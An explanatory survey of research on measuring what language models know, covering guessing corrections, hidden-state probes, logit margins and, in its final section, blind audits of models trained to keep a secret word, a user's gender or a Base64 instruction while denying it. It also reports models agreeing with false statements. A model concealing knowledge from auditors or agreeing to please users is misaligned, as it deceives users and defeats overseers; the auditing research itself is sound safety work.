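Guessing raises recognition scores far more than recall scores, so a fair comparison needs a correction. The usual one assumes that the model recognizes a share k of the answers and guesses blindly on the rest. With m options, its expected score s is

s = k + (1 − k)/m, so k = (s − 1/m) / (1 − 1/m)

A score of 70% on four-option questions becomes (0.70 − 0.25)/0.75, or 60%, after correcting for guessing. Out of 100 questions, the model recognized 60 answers and guessed on the other 40, getting ten right by luck.

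For true-or-false statements, the same reasoning gives

k = share of true statements accepted + share of false statements rejected − 1

This correction works even if the model says "true" more often than "false" when guessing, because the bias raises one share as much as it lowers the other. It considerably changes Davidson and colleagues' averages for prices, scores and lottery numbers.

| Model | Correct answers to open questions | True statements accepted | False statements rejected | Recognition after correction |
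|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4 | 45% | 82% | 64% | 46% |
| GPT-5.4 mini | 30% | 71% | 54% | 25% |
| GPT-5.4 nano | 0% | 49% | 29% | −22% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 65% | 82% | 83% | 65% |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 62% | 89% | 75% | 64% |
| Gemini 3.1 Flash Lite | 36% | 78% | 56% | 34% |

GPT-5.4 judged 73% of statements correctly but produced only 45% of the answers, a gap of 28 points. Correcting for guessing reduces the gap to one point. After this correction, none of the six models recognized appreciably more than it recalled on average. Davidson and colleagues note that the gaps they report for these averages don't include the correction.

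Averages over 23 years and three kinds of fact can hide a gap between recognition and recall for some years or kinds of fact. For basketball games from around 2013, corrected recognition is 68%, compared with 50% for recall. The correction is also crude, since it assumes a model either knows an answer for certain or knows nothing about it. Still, the averages alone are not evidence that these models recognize more than they can recall. The training experiments are stronger evidence, because recognition rose well above chance in them while recall was still near zero.

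The negative value for GPT-5.4 nano means it accepted false statements more often than true ones. Ignorance alone would give a value near zero, so something else, perhaps the wording of the prompts, must have affected its verdicts.

### A bias to agree

GPT-5.4 accepted 82% of true statements but rejected only 64% of false ones, so it tended to agree with whatever the user proposed. Raising the reasoning effort from low to medium increased this bias in GPT-5.4 mini. The model accepted 91% of true statements, up from 71%, but it also accepted 57% of false ones, up from 46%. Part of the apparent gain in knowledge was therefore a greater tendency to agree, which a test using only true statements would miss. In Gemini 3.1 Flash Lite, more effort removed the bias, but mainly because the model accepted fewer true statements.

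The extra effort hardly changed recall in any of the six models. Calderon and colleagues found a large effect of thinking on WikiProfile, but they compared no thinking with some, while Davidson and colleagues compared low effort with medium. A little thinking may provide most of the benefit. Lottery numbers also have few related facts that could help a model recall them.

Models sometimes judge a statement by guessing how the prompt was made rather than by remembering the fact. When Gemini 3.1 Pro judged lottery numbers from 2002, it reasoned in one response that statements in such prompts usually match the underlying data, and accepted them. In another, it reasoned that such specific numbers were probably invented to test it. An examiner who saw only the verdict could mistake either response for knowledge.

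### Close and easy distractors

To study close distractors, Davidson and colleagues used the Billboard Hot 100, a weekly chart of popular songs in the United States. They asked whether a given song held a given position in a given week. Some false statements named a random song from the top ten, and others named the song that held the same position one, three or five weeks earlier or later.

The models were worse at rejecting songs from nearby weeks than random songs. According to a statistical model that controls for the year and the number of weeks between the charts, the odds that GPT-5.4 correctly rejected a song from a nearby week were 42% lower than for a random one. If it rejected 80% of the random songs, it would reject about 70% of those from nearby weeks. Mistakes were most common for songs a week away.

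Davidson and colleagues compare this with their training experiments, in which models accepted both the old and the new version of a fact. The comparison is plausible for GPT-5.4, which made more mistakes with songs from earlier weeks. But Gemini 3 Flash made about as many mistakes with songs from later weeks as with songs from earlier ones, and the later songs could not yet have been out of date. A simpler explanation for Gemini is that it had learned roughly when a song was popular but not its exact position each week. Either way, a score against random songs would overstate how precise these models' knowledge of the chart is.

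### Faults of multiple-choice tests

The correction for guessing assumes that all the wrong options look equally plausible to a model that doesn't know the answer. WikiProfile's direct question about the bassist of Love and Money offers Bobby Paterson, James Grant, Neil Cunningham and Stuart Kerr as options. A model that knows Grant as the singer and Kerr as the drummer can eliminate both and then has a 50% chance of guessing correctly. If a model could eliminate two wrong options on every question and scored 70%, its corrected score would be 40% instead of 60%.

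Some models also favor an option because of its position, such as first in the list. Calderon and colleagues shuffled the options so that the correct answer appeared in each position twice across eight attempts. A model that always chose the second option would be right twice and fail, and one that guessed at random on each attempt would pass a given question less than 3% of the time.

Neither measure detects a consistent wrong belief or a consistent lucky guess. If a model picks Paterson every time because the name sounds Scottish, it will pass with eight out of eight correct. Repeating a question eight times reduces random error but doesn't provide eight independent pieces of evidence.

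Multiple-choice tests can also understate what a model knows. *Bridging the Knowledge-Prediction Gap in LLMs on Multiple-Choice Questions* (Park, Pyun and Jo, 2026) compared the options chosen by two open models of seven to eight billion parameters with predictions from probes trained on the models' hidden states. On TruthfulQA, a set of questions about common misconceptions, the probes picked the correct option about 20 percentage points more often than the models did. On tests of ordinary knowledge, such as science and medical questions, the difference ranged from slightly negative to 3.4 points.

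In another test, the correct answer to about half the questions was that the text didn't contain enough information. Llama 3.1 8B chose that option in only 13–27% of cases, while the probes chose it in 38–51%. Better probe scores suggest that a tempting distractor or a tendency to avoid "undetermined" can cause errors even when a model has the knowledge to answer correctly. But the researchers trained the probes on the correct answers to similar questions, so the probes may have learned what correct options tend to look like. For most factual questions, the models and probes scored similarly, which suggests that these models' choices were a fair guide to what a simple probe could read.

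### Scoring free answers

A model that answers in its own words gets no clues from multiple-choice options, but someone then has to decide which answers are correct. With millions of responses, researchers use another language model as the grader. Calderon and colleagues used Gemini 2.5 Pro, which agreed with a grader based on GPT-5 on 98.2% of 4,160 responses.

Many of the disagreements were about how exact an answer must be. When asked how many iPhone 11s were sold, a model answered approximately 160 million, and the reference answer was 159.2 million. The Gemini grader accepted this, but GPT-5 did not. For a temple whose full name is Swaminarayan Akshardham, a model answered "Akshardham", which GPT-5 marked correct and Gemini marked only partly correct.

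High agreement makes it unlikely that the choice of grader changed the main results. It is weaker evidence that the grades were right, because models from different companies can make the same mistakes. The researchers also checked questions by hand when the strongest models all failed them. They examined 237 facts this way and removed 43 with faulty questions. In another sample of 50 facts on which three of four strong models had failed, they found three errors. Faulty questions therefore probably cause a small share of the remaining recall failures.

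Refusals also make recall and recognition harder to compare. GPT-5.4 nano declined to answer most open questions about poorly covered facts, but no model in Davidson and colleagues' survey declined to judge a statement. Counting refusals as errors therefore lowers recall scores but not recognition scores, so a model trained to be cautious will appear to have a larger gap between the two.

Calderon and colleagues excluded refusals and partly correct answers from the grade, so a model that gives three correct answers, one wrong answer and four refusals gets 0.75 and passes. Excluding them is reasonable when the aim is to find out what a model has stored, but the grade then overstates how often a user would receive the answer. The choice made little difference in their study. Counting partly correct answers as just above the pass mark changed Gemini 3 Pro's encoding rate by only 0.1 points.

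### Newer models

Neither survey covers Anthropic's Claude models, and the newest models they include are GPT-5.4 and Gemini 3.1 Pro. In an August 2026 post, Calderon and colleagues repeat that the strongest models encode nearly all the facts but struggle to recall many of them. No comparable survey appears to cover later models such as GPT-6 Astra.

Repeating the WikiProfile survey on Astra would also require changing the method, because the encoding tests depend on switching off thinking, which OpenAI doesn't allow for Astra.

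## Measurements from token probabilities and hidden states

The surveys of released models counted the answers that models gave. An examiner who can see token probabilities or hidden states can also score an answer that the model would hardly ever produce. If the right answer scores higher than the wrong ones, the model may have stored the fact without being able to recall it. Researchers have found large differences between these scores and the answers models give, but they disagree about how much comes from stored knowledge and how much from the method of measurement.

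### Five scores for a candidate answer

Suppose the examiner has a question q and a candidate answer a that is n tokens long. Researchers use five main scores:

- **Probability:** P(a | q), the product of the probabilities of the answer's tokens.
- **Length-normalized probability:** P(a | q)^(1/n), the geometric mean of those token probabilities. This stops long answers from scoring low just because they have more tokens.
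- **P(True):** the probability that the model replies "true" when the examiner shows it the question and the answer and asks whether the answer is correct.
- **Logit margin:** m = z(yes) − z(no), the difference between the raw scores of the two possible verdicts.
- **Probe score:** 1 / (1 + e^−(w·h + b)), where h is the hidden state after the model has processed the question and answer. The examiner learns w and b from answers already labelled correct or incorrect.

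The first two scores measure how readily the model would produce the answer, and the next two measure how the model would evaluate it. Unlike the other measurements, the probe uses hidden states and needs labelled examples.

P(True) and the logit margin can be the same measurement on two scales. Gekhman and colleagues computed P(True) from the logits of just two replies, "A" for correct and "B" for incorrect. In that case

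P(True) = 1 / (1 + e^−m)

so a margin of zero gives 0.5 and a margin of 3.9 gives 0.98. Ranking answers by either one gives the same order.

### Ranking answers to one question

To compare scores, Gekhman and colleagues pair every correct candidate with every wrong one and define

K = pairs in which the correct answer scores higher / all pairs

A stricter measure, K*, is 1 if the score gets every pair right and 0 otherwise. The full definition averages K over all wordings of a question, though the experiment used only one wording per question.

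One question in the study was "Which company is Volvo B58 produced by?" The Volvo B58 is a bus made by Volvo Buses, but BMW makes an engine also called the B58. These are the scores from Gemma 2 9B, with both "Volvo Buses" and "Volvo" counted as correct.

| Candidate | Correct? | Probability | Length-normalized | P(True) | Probe |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Volvo Buses | Yes | about 0 | 0.001 | 0.980 | 0.465 |
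| Volvo | Yes | 0.012 | 0.110 | 0.926 | 0.080 |
| BMW | No | 0.761 | 0.873 | 0.941 | 0.024 |
| BMW Group | No | 0.001 | 0.114 | 0.980 | 0.065 |
| BMW engines | No | about 0 | 0.036 | 0.245 | 0.028 |
| Stellantis | No | about 0 | 0.041 | about 0 | 0.002 |
| **K** | | **3/8** | **2/8** | **5/8** | **8/8** |

Pairing each of the two correct candidates with each of the four wrong ones gives eight pairs. By probability, "Volvo" ranks above every wrong answer except "BMW", and "Volvo Buses" ranks last, so three of the eight pairs are in the right order. Length normalization makes the ranking worse because it moves the longer "BMW Group" just above "Volvo". P(True) gives "Volvo Buses" and "BMW Group" the same score, and K does not count a tie as correct.

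The probe ranks all eight pairs correctly, though it scores "Volvo" only slightly above "BMW Group" (0.080 versus 0.065). It also scores all six candidates below 0.5, so an examiner who used that cutoff to accept or reject single answers would reject them all. K doesn't reflect this because it measures only the order of the candidates.

Most studies instead use the AUC (area under the ROC curve), which is the probability that a randomly chosen correct answer scores higher than a randomly chosen wrong one, with half credit for ties. Researchers usually pool the answers to all questions before computing it, so a score can have a high AUC just because it is higher for easy questions. For example, suppose an easy question has nine correct answers and one wrong one, and a hard question has one correct answer and nine wrong ones. A score that gives 0.9 to every answer to the easy question and 0.1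 to every answer to the hard one has an AUC of 0.90, but its K is zero because all answers to the same question get the same score.

Question difficulty accounts for much of what probes detect. *Operational Proto-Introspection in Looped Language Models* (2026) predicted, before a model stated an answer, whether the answer would be correct. Token probabilities combined with six features of the question reached an AUC of 0.681, and hidden states alone reached 0.683. Adding the hidden states to the other features raised the AUC by about 0.05. In *Geometry of Confabulation and Refusal in Small Language Models* (2026), hidden states improved predictions of correctness by 2.4 percentage points over the best baseline that used only the prompt, which was within the noise. The improvement was larger, at 7.4 points, for predicting whether a model would refuse or make something up. The paper's explanation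 is that hidden states must encode a refusal because it is the model's own decision, but need not encode correctness, which depends on the outside world.

### Hidden knowledge in three open models

Gekhman and colleagues say that a model has hidden knowledge if some internal score gives a higher average K than every external score, by a statistically significant margin. Internal scores can use hidden states, while external scores can use only token probabilities.

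Under the definition, one good internal score is enough to support the claim, but the researchers would have to rule out every possible external score. They tested the first three scores in the list above, and found in early trials that asking the model to state its confidence as a number worked poorly. A better external score could still shrink the gap.

Their test had about 1,700 questions on four kinds of fact: who someone is married to, who wrote a work, which company makes a product and which record label represents a musician. They chose these because the answers are hard to guess and easy to mark. For each question, they sampled 1,000 answers from Llama 3 8B, Mistral 7B or Gemma 2 9B, and added the dataset's own answer if the model had not produced it. Another language model marked the answers. After checking 1,080 of its verdicts by hand, the researchers estimated that over 99% of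 the full set were right.

The probe had the highest average K for all three models and all four kinds of fact. On average, its K was 40% higher (for example, 0.70 instead of 0.50) than that of P(True), which was always the best external score. The average gap was 57% for Gemma and 14% for Llama, which implies a little under 50% for Mistral.

For 56% of the questions, none of the 1,000 sampled answers was correct. In 9% of all questions, the probe ranked the added correct answer above every wrong one, although the model had never produced it. This is too often to be luck, since spouse questions had more than 200 distinct candidates each on average, and a random ranking would put the correct one first less than 1% of the time.

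The researchers report a stricter count of 7.2%, which also requires the correct answer to have a probability below 1%. That condition can hardly explain the drop from 9%, because an answer with a probability of 1% would be missing from 1,000 samples only about four times in 100,000. The two counts probably differ in some other way.

Using the models' hidden knowledge improved their answers only slightly. Greedy decoding was right for 21.2% of questions. Choosing the sampled answer with the highest probability raised this to 22.3%, and choosing the one with the highest probe score raised it to 23.7%. When the dataset's answers were added to the candidates, choosing by probe score was right for 32.0%, but this requires already having the correct answer.

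### A model that always says yes

Another experiment suggests that much of the knowledge attributed to hidden states is already visible in the logits. Villuri, Shaik and Doboli (2026), in *When Do Internal Probes Beat Reading the Answer?*, gave Qwen3-0.6B, a very small model, 1,200 short yes-or-no logic problems, each with a list of premises and a proposed conclusion. Half the conclusions were valid. The rest differed from a valid one by a single change of meaning, such as swapping "application" and "module" in a sentence about which one had passed its tests.

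The model output "yes" all 1,200 times, so it scored exactly 50%, or zero after correcting for guessing. But a probe trained on other logical structures separated valid from invalid conclusions with an AUC of 0.96. The logit margin, which needs no training, had an AUC of 0.89.

The margin was therefore higher for most valid conclusions than for most invalid ones, but positive for all of them. Its mean was 4.6 standard deviations above zero, where the reply changes from yes to no. Villuri and colleagues moved this threshold from zero to about 2.9, choosing the value using 29 of the 30 logical structures and testing it on the remaining one. This raised accuracy to 81%.

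That is about what an AUC of 0.89 should allow. Suppose the margins for valid and invalid conclusions follow two normal curves of equal width, with centres d standard deviations apart. Then

AUC = Φ(d/√2) and best accuracy = Φ(d/2)

where Φ(x) is the share of a standard normal distribution below x. The margin's AUC, 0.887 before rounding, gives d = 1.71 and a best accuracy of 80%. The probe's 0.964 gives 90%, and its measured accuracy was 89.8%.

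Setting the threshold at the median margin worked equally well, but only because the examiner knew that half the conclusions were valid. The best threshold also depends on the prompt. A threshold chosen for one wording gave 77–83% accuracy on wordings with a similar offset, but only 63–75% when the offset differed by two standard deviations.

An examiner who sees only the model's text can't measure the margin but can still change it through the prompt. Including four worked examples moved the average margin almost exactly to zero and raised accuracy to about 81%, while keeping the margins in largely the same order. Letting the model reason at length raised accuracy to 90%, so reasoning must have done more than correct the threshold.

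### Miscalibrated, concealed or absent

Villuri and colleagues use the margin and the probe to distinguish three reasons why a model's verdicts may be no better than chance.

| Diagnosis | AUC of the margin | AUC of the probe | What would help |
|---|---|---|---|
| Miscalibrated | High | High | Moving the threshold |
| Concealed | Near 0.5 | High | Access to hidden states |
| Absent | Near 0.5 | Near 0.5 | Nothing, as far as a linear probe can show |

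Qwen3-0.6B was mostly miscalibrated, with some concealment, because the probe's AUC was 0.076 higher than the margin's. This difference fell to 0.010 in a four-billion-parameter model and 0.008 in an eight-billion-parameter model. The largest model also gave neither a yes nor a no in 113 of its 1,200 free-form replies, which lowered its accuracy to 85%. Applying a fitted threshold to its margin gave 94% accuracy.

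The second test was a maze task. An ant follows a series of moves on a grid, and the model has to judge whether a proposed final position is right. Each false position was the true end of another ant's path, so the model could not tell that it was false from the position alone. On long paths, the margin's AUC was 0.54 and the probe's was 0.58, and the researchers diagnose the knowledge as absent. On short paths, the margin's AUC was 0.59 and the probe's was 0.70. This gap of about 0.12 is larger than any in the logic test, so concealment is not always small, though the probe was still far from reliable on these paths.

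Information labeled "absent" may still be in the network, because a linear probe can miss information stored in a more complicated form. Few studies have tried to find information stored this way.

The researchers also had models write their own conclusions and tried to predict which were correct. When keywords determined the marks, ten features of the visible text, such as its length and whether the sentence was complete, predicted correctness as well as hidden states did. When two stronger language models did the marking, the text features predicted correctness better than hidden-state probes for the four-billion-parameter model, with AUCs of 0.95–0.97 against 0.82–0.84. The models often failed by writing fragments, which are visible in the text, so a probe that predicts correctness here may have learned to recognize fragments.

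### Can a wrong threshold explain the Inside-Out gap?

Villuri and colleagues conclude that most of what earlier work calls hidden knowledge is already in the output logits. That may be true of studies that compare a probe with the model's stated verdicts, but it doesn't follow for *Inside-Out*, which compared its probe with the logits.

Adding a constant c to every score can't change which of two answers scores higher:

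s(q, a) + c > s(q, a′) + c exactly when s(q, a) > s(q, a′)

K therefore stays the same even if the threshold is badly placed, and even if the size of the error differs between questions. In the Volvo example, subtracting 3 from every margin would turn the model's verdicts on "BMW" and "Volvo" from yes to no, but "BMW" would still rank above "Volvo", and K would still be 5/8.

Rounding could be a small exception, because ties lower K when a model's margins are so large that many values of P(True) round to the same number. Ranking by the margin instead of the probability would reduce this problem.

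The gap between the probe and P(True) would count as concealment in Villuri and colleagues' terms. It is much larger than the 0.008 they measured in a model of similar size, but the two results are hard to compare because they use different measures of ranking, and one concerns logical conclusions whose premises are in the prompt while the other concerns stored facts.

The wording of the prompt could explain part of the gap. P(True) depended on the letters "A" and "B", and Villuri and colleagues found that arbitrary letters can badly distort a model's scores. With one arrangement of letters, the margin of a four-billion-parameter model had an AUC of 0.03, meaning that it ranked almost every pair the wrong way. Using a different pair of labels can fix the ranking, which changing the threshold cannot do.

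Gemma had the largest gap, 57%, but may also have had the least suitable prompt. It doesn't accept a separate system prompt, so Gekhman and colleagues joined the system and user prompts to obtain P(True). Joining them hadn't worked well enough when they asked Gemma for answers, so they had written a new prompt for that task. A better prompt for P(True) might have narrowed the gap.

### What the probe may have learned from its training

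The probe also had the advantage of being trained on labelled examples. Gekhman and colleagues used 2,000 questions that the model had answered correctly, with one correct and one incorrect answer to each, but they did not train any external score. Some of the gap could therefore come from comparing a trained method with untrained ones.

If a probe is trained on the model's ordinary right and wrong answers, most right answers come from questions the model knows and most wrong ones from questions it doesn't. The probe may then learn to detect whether the model knows the subject, which doesn't help it choose between two answers to the same question. Using a right and a wrong answer to each known question, as the researchers did, avoids this problem.

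But the correct and wrong answers still differed in other ways. The correct ones were the model's greedy answers and matched the dataset's spelling exactly, while the wrong ones were sampled at temperature 2, which produces more unusual text. The probe could have learned to give higher scores to probable answers, answers spelled like those in the dataset, or names that look real.

The results rule out the first possibility as a full explanation, since the probe rated the improbable "Volvo Buses" far above the probable "BMW". The other two remain open, and they matter most for answers the models never produced. In those cases, the only correct candidate came from the dataset and all the wrong ones came from the model. If the probe favored names in the dataset's style, it would rate the correct answer higher even if the model didn't know the fact.

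Some answers may also be right more often than others. One company makes many products, and one label represents many musicians, so "Volvo Buses" could have been the correct answer to several training questions. The researchers removed test questions from the training set but don't describe removing shared answers. Shared answers can't explain the whole gap, because the probe also did better on questions about marriages, where the same answer is rarely correct for more than one question.

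Cues like these can be hard to anticipate. *Operational Proto-Introspection in Looped Language Models* compared correct and incorrect responses to the same question, which removes any effect of question difficulty. In one set of 237 pairs, the correct response stated its final answer later in 78% of pairs, and the probe's signal followed this timing.

### Controls that would decide

Nobody has shown that the *Inside-Out* probe depends on such cues. The two explanations predict different results on each of four further tests, which would help decide between them.

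| Test | If the probe detects stored facts | If it uses cues or benefits from training |
|---|---|---|
| Train a classifier on the external scores and the answer's visible features, with the same labels | The probe keeps most of its lead | The lead shrinks or disappears |
| Give the probe the answer without its question, or with a different question | K falls to about 0.5 | K stays high |
| Add wrong answers from the same dataset, and keep test answers out of training | The correct answer stays near the top | The new wrong answers rank about as high |
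| Repeat the test on a copy of the model that never saw the facts | K falls to about 0.5 | K hardly changes |

The first test can mislead when hidden-state values far outnumber visible features. In *Operational Proto-Introspection in Looped Language Models*, a classifier given 24,576 hidden-state values and a handful of visible features put almost no weight on the visible ones. It therefore scored the same as a classifier given only hidden states, which made the visible features look useless. Compressing the hidden states first made the comparison fairer.

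Villuri and colleagues ran a version of the second test on their logic problems. The probe's AUC was 0.96 with the right premises, 0.83 with premises from another problem and 0.82 with none. Much of its success therefore came from how plausible the conclusion sounded. For conclusions that only swapped the roles of two things, removing the premises lowered the AUC from 0.92 to 0.59, so the probe was detecting real logical relations in those cases. For negated conclusions, the AUC was still 0.93 without any premises.

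A common control for probes, which John Hewitt and Percy Liang proposed in 2019, is to train a second probe of the same kind on meaningless labels. The difference between the two probes' scores is the first one's selectivity. *Chain-of-Thought Hidden States Reveal Task-Solving Directions for Direct Answers* (2026) applies this control to probes that predict whether a hidden state from a model's reasoning will help the model answer directly. States from early in the reasoning help more often, so a probe could succeed by detecting position alone. The control therefore shuffles the labels among states at the same position. Probes trained on the real labels beat those trained on the shuffled labels by 0.26–0.28 in AUC on average.

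Such a control shows that a probe has learned more than position, or more than it could learn by memorizing arbitrary labels. But shuffling the labels on the *Inside-Out* answers would break the labels' link with spelling as well as with truth, so a probe that relied on spelling would still beat the control.

The fourth test is the most direct because the examiner controls what each copy of the model has learned. Ye and colleagues point out that studies of outputs and studies of internal states rarely check what the model saw in training. Planting facts would solve this problem. In Allen-Zhu and Li's experiment with invented biographies, the probes' success depended on the model's training text, so it did not come from the labels alone. Researchers have also tried internal methods on models trained to keep a secret, where they again know what there is to find.

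### Does a model's own state predict its success best?

If a model's hidden states contain knowledge particular to that model, they should predict its successes better than another model's hidden states do. Ashuach, Gretz and colleagues (2026) tested this in *Masked by Consensus* with Qwen 2.5 7B, Llama 3.1 8B and Gemma 2 9B. They trained probes to predict from the question alone whether a given model would answer correctly. Some probes used that model's own hidden states, and others used another model's hidden states for the same question.

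On the full test sets, a model's own states had no general advantage. For factual questions they were clearly better only for Gemma, and for mathematics they were not better for any model. One reason is that the models tend to succeed and fail on the same questions (about 80% of the factual ones and 75% of the mathematical ones), so a probe that predicts Llama's success will usually predict Gemma's too.

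The researchers then looked only at questions that one model answered correctly and the other did not. A small advantage now appeared in all nine combinations of model and factual dataset, but still not in mathematics. For factual questions, the advantage began about a quarter to two-fifths of the way through the network and grew in later layers, which would fit a signal that arises as the model retrieves a fact. The overall pattern held when they added the larger Qwen 3 32B, with weaker results on one of the three factual datasets.

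The predictions were too poor to be of much use to an examiner. For Gemma on TriviaQA, a set of general knowledge questions, the advantage was 0.034 in average AUC, which the paper also gives as 6.8% of the distance to a perfect score. That distance was therefore 0.50, so the AUC was about 0.50 for the best other model's states and 0.53 for Gemma's own. Similar calculations for TriviaQA and another factual dataset, HotpotQA, give AUCs of roughly 0.5 to 0.57 for the models' own states.

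The choice of questions also puts the other model's probe at a disadvantage. The other model is wrong whenever the target model is right, so any information about the other model's own success makes the probe's predictions about the target worse. The measured advantage may therefore overstate how much the target's own states reveal. But in every pair, each model's own states predicted its success better than the other model's states did, which wouldn't happen if one model simply represented questions better than the others.

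These probes predict whether a model will succeed, so they measure something closer to a person's feeling of knowing than to knowledge of the answer. A model could represent Lyon and Paris equally well as answers to a question and still have a hidden state from which a probe predicts failure.

### Editing the state to match a probe

Park and colleagues found that their probes were more accurate than the models' own multiple-choice answers on common misconceptions. They call this difference the knowledge-prediction gap and tried to close it by editing hidden states.

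The KAPPA method uses two linear probes on the same hidden state. One predicts the correct option, and the other predicts the option the model will choose. KAPPA makes the smallest change to the hidden state that makes the second probe's scores match the first's, and the model then continues from the edited state. On TruthfulQA, which tests common misconceptions, this raised Llama 3.1 8B's accuracy from 56.7% to as much as 73.5%. The first probe's accuracy was 76.3%.

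The result shows that these directions in the hidden state affect the model's choice, but it is weaker evidence that the model already knew the answers. KAPPA writes the probe's prediction into the hidden state, so accuracy would also rise if the probe relied on cues in the options.

Tests on other material show that the large gains depended mostly on the multiple-choice format or on the particular dataset. Probes trained on one dataset often failed to help on another, though some helped when the datasets required similar skills. When Qwen 2.5 7B answered the TruthfulQA questions in its own words, KAPPA raised accuracy from 41.7% to 44.2%. On school mathematics problems, accuracy fell slightly, from 91.6% to 90.7%.

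Park and colleagues compared KAPPA with two other ways of changing a model's internal processing or decoding, but they did not compare it with a correction to the answer logits. On the questions where Llama tended to avoid "undetermined", adding a constant to that option's logit might have closed part of the gap without access to hidden states.

### Economic statistics that models estimate

A probe can outperform a model's answers without finding a stored fact, and this is easier to see when the answers are numbers. In *Revealing economic facts*, Buckmann, Nguyen and Hill (2025) gave Llama 3 8B unfinished sentences such as "The population in Orange County, California in 2019 was". They compared the number Llama produced with an estimate from a linear model trained on Llama's hidden states. The data covered 3,142 US counties, and they tested the linear model only on counties in US states that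 were not in its training data. The table gives the rank correlation between the estimates and the true figures, where 1 means the two rankings match exactly.

| Statistic | Model's written answer | Linear model on hidden states |
|---|---|---|
| County population | 0.90 | 0.87 |
| County unemployment rate | 0.65 | 0.63 |
| County GDP per person | 0.46 | 0.61 |
| Share of mortgages at least 90 days overdue | 0.41 | 0.71 |
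| Businesses per 100,000 people | 0.03 | 0.68 |
| Total assets of US listed companies | 0.81 | 0.93 |

Estimates from the hidden states were much better than the written answers for obscure statistics, but no better or slightly worse for common ones. About 50 labelled examples were enough for the linear model to beat the written answers on nearly every statistic. Reasoning did not close this gap, as a 32-billion-parameter reasoning model did not give consistently better estimates than the ordinary model it was based on, despite using a median of 1,767 tokens per answer instead of eight.

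Llama's hidden states may represent that a county is poor, rural or in the South, and the linear model may learn from the labelled examples how such features relate to mortgage arrears. The result therefore doesn't mean that Llama had stored each county's rate of overdue mortgages.

Two of Buckmann and colleagues' findings support this interpretation. For US companies, hidden states from a prompt with only the company's name gave estimates of most statistics that were as good as those from prompts that mentioned the statistic. A model trained on the other statistics in a dataset was usually less accurate on a new statistic than the written answers were, so it had not learned a general way to read stored numbers.

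Adding the model's own written answers as rough labels improved the results without requiring any true figures for the new statistic. The resulting estimates beat the written answers by an average of 7.2 percentage points in rank correlation. The training data's only values for that statistic came from the model itself, so the improvement must have come from the hidden states or from what the estimator learned from the other statistics. The improvement could still reflect better estimation rather than recall of the true figures.

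The written answers gave the exact population of many counties, especially large ones, but for other statistics they clustered on a few values. The linear model's estimates were spread more realistically but did not reproduce exact figures. For population, the written answers are therefore better evidence of a memorized number than the linear model's estimates.

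## Blind tests of auditing methods

Nobody knows which county statistics Llama 3 8B has stored, so a researcher who finds none in its hidden states can't tell whether the method failed or the statistics were never there. A blind test avoids this problem by using models that someone has deliberately changed. One person gives a model a secret, removes a fact from it or plants a flaw in it, and an auditor who doesn't know the answer tries to work out what was changed. The first person can then count what the auditor missed. The test also needs some unaltered models to measure false alarms, because an auditor who reported a flaw in every model would never miss one.

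### Models with a secret word

In *Towards eliciting latent knowledge from LLMs with mechanistic interpretability* (May 2025), Cywiński, Ryd and colleagues trained 20 copies of Gemma 2 9B to play a guessing game like Taboo. Each copy had its own secret word, drawn from 1,000 common English nouns. The training conversations contained hints but never the word itself, so each copy had to work out its word. The copies also learned not to confirm a correct guess.

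The researchers then tried to recover each word from the model's responses to ten prompts. Some methods used only text, while others used hidden states.

| Method | Correct guesses | Right at least once in ten prompts |
|---|---|---|
| Asking for the word | 0% | 0% |
| More elaborate prompts | 2% | 18% |
| Starting the model's reply for it | 2% | 15% |
| The same, after three turns of the game | 58% | 70% |
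| Another language model guessing from the hints | 55% | 95% |
| Logit lens, one guess | 17% | 35% |
| Sparse autoencoder, one guess | 12% | 35% |
| Logit lens, five guesses | 35% | 75% |
| Sparse autoencoder, five guesses | 35% | 55% |

The internal methods worked better than direct questions at finding the secret word, but another model did better still by guessing from the hints alone. The hints show that the model had stored the word, so the direct questions failed to detect something it knew. However, a secret is easy to find when the model repeatedly describes it, and the researchers doubt that guessing from hints would work for a hidden goal.

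### The logit lens and sparse autoencoders

The logit lens computes token probabilities from a hidden state in an earlier layer, as if the remaining layers did not exist.

In the word-guessing study, the auditor went through these steps:

1. Let the model write a hint, and record the hidden state at layer 32 for every token of it.
2. Convert each hidden state into probabilities for all the tokens in the vocabulary.
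3. Average each token's probability over the whole hint.
4. Discard the tokens that appear in the hint, since the model never writes its secret word, and report the most probable of the rest.

In the model whose word was "smile", the probability of "smile" peaked between about layers 30 and 37, although the model did not write the word.

A sparse autoencoder is a separate network that rewrites a hidden state h as a sum of a few items from a large dictionary:

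h ≈ b + Σ a_f v_f

Each v_f is a fixed vector called a feature, and a_f is its strength in this hidden state. Training makes the sum as close to h as possible while keeping most of the strengths at zero. Many features correspond to recognizable concepts. The researchers used a ready-made autoencoder with about 16,000 features, picked the features with the highest average strength over the hint, and translated each one into a token.

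Some features are strong in almost any text and reveal nothing. In a second study, Cywiński, Ryd and colleagues (2025), in *Eliciting Secret Knowledge from Language Models*, therefore ranked features by

score(f) = average strength × log(1/d_f)

where d_f is how often the feature is active in ordinary text. With natural logarithms, a feature with strength 10 that is active on one token in 1,000 scores 69. A feature three times as strong that is active on half of all tokens scores only 21.

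### Three kinds of secret

The October study used three kinds of secret. The first was again a secret word. In the second, Gemma learned to give advice suited to the user's gender while denying that it knew the gender. In the third, the much larger Llama 3.3 70B followed an instruction written in Base64, which encodes text as a string of letters and digits, while refusing to reveal what the instruction said.

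The auditor was a small language model that was told what kind of secret to look for. Its input was one exchange and whatever the method being tested had extracted. The table shows the results when the audited model was pressed in the prompt to reveal its secret.

| What the auditor received | Secret word | Hidden instruction | User's gender |
|---|---|---|---|
| The exchange alone | 1% | 13 | 50% |
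| Logit lens tokens | 4% | 21 | 66% |
| Tokens whose vectors are closest to the hidden state | 3% | 52 | 58% |
| Autoencoder features, as tokens | 3% | 42 | 61% |
| Autoencoder features, as descriptions | 1% | 26 | 87% |
| A reply written with noise added to the hidden states | 1% | 17 | 57% |
| The rest of a reply that the auditor had begun | 4% | 96 | 95% |
| The rest of a user message that the auditor had begun | 7% | 97 | 98% |

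For the hidden instruction, GPT-4 scored each of five guesses from 0 to 100 for similarity to the real instruction, and the best score counted, so the figures are not percentages of correct guesses. For gender, random guessing would be right half the time, and correcting for this lowers the 87% to 74%.

Text methods did best in all three settings, but two of these methods require more access than an ordinary chat window gives. The auditor must be able to write part of the model's reply or have the model write the user's side of the conversation. An auditor whose interface allows neither would have to rely on weaker methods.

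The internal methods work only while the model is using its secret. A model can refuse to name its word without representing the word, which would explain the scores of 1–4% in the first column. When the prompts asked for hints instead, the auditor guessed 42% of the words from the text alone and 84–85% with tokens from any of the internal methods. Tokens from the original Gemma, which had no secret, lowered the score to 9–30%, so the useful signal came from training the model on the secret.

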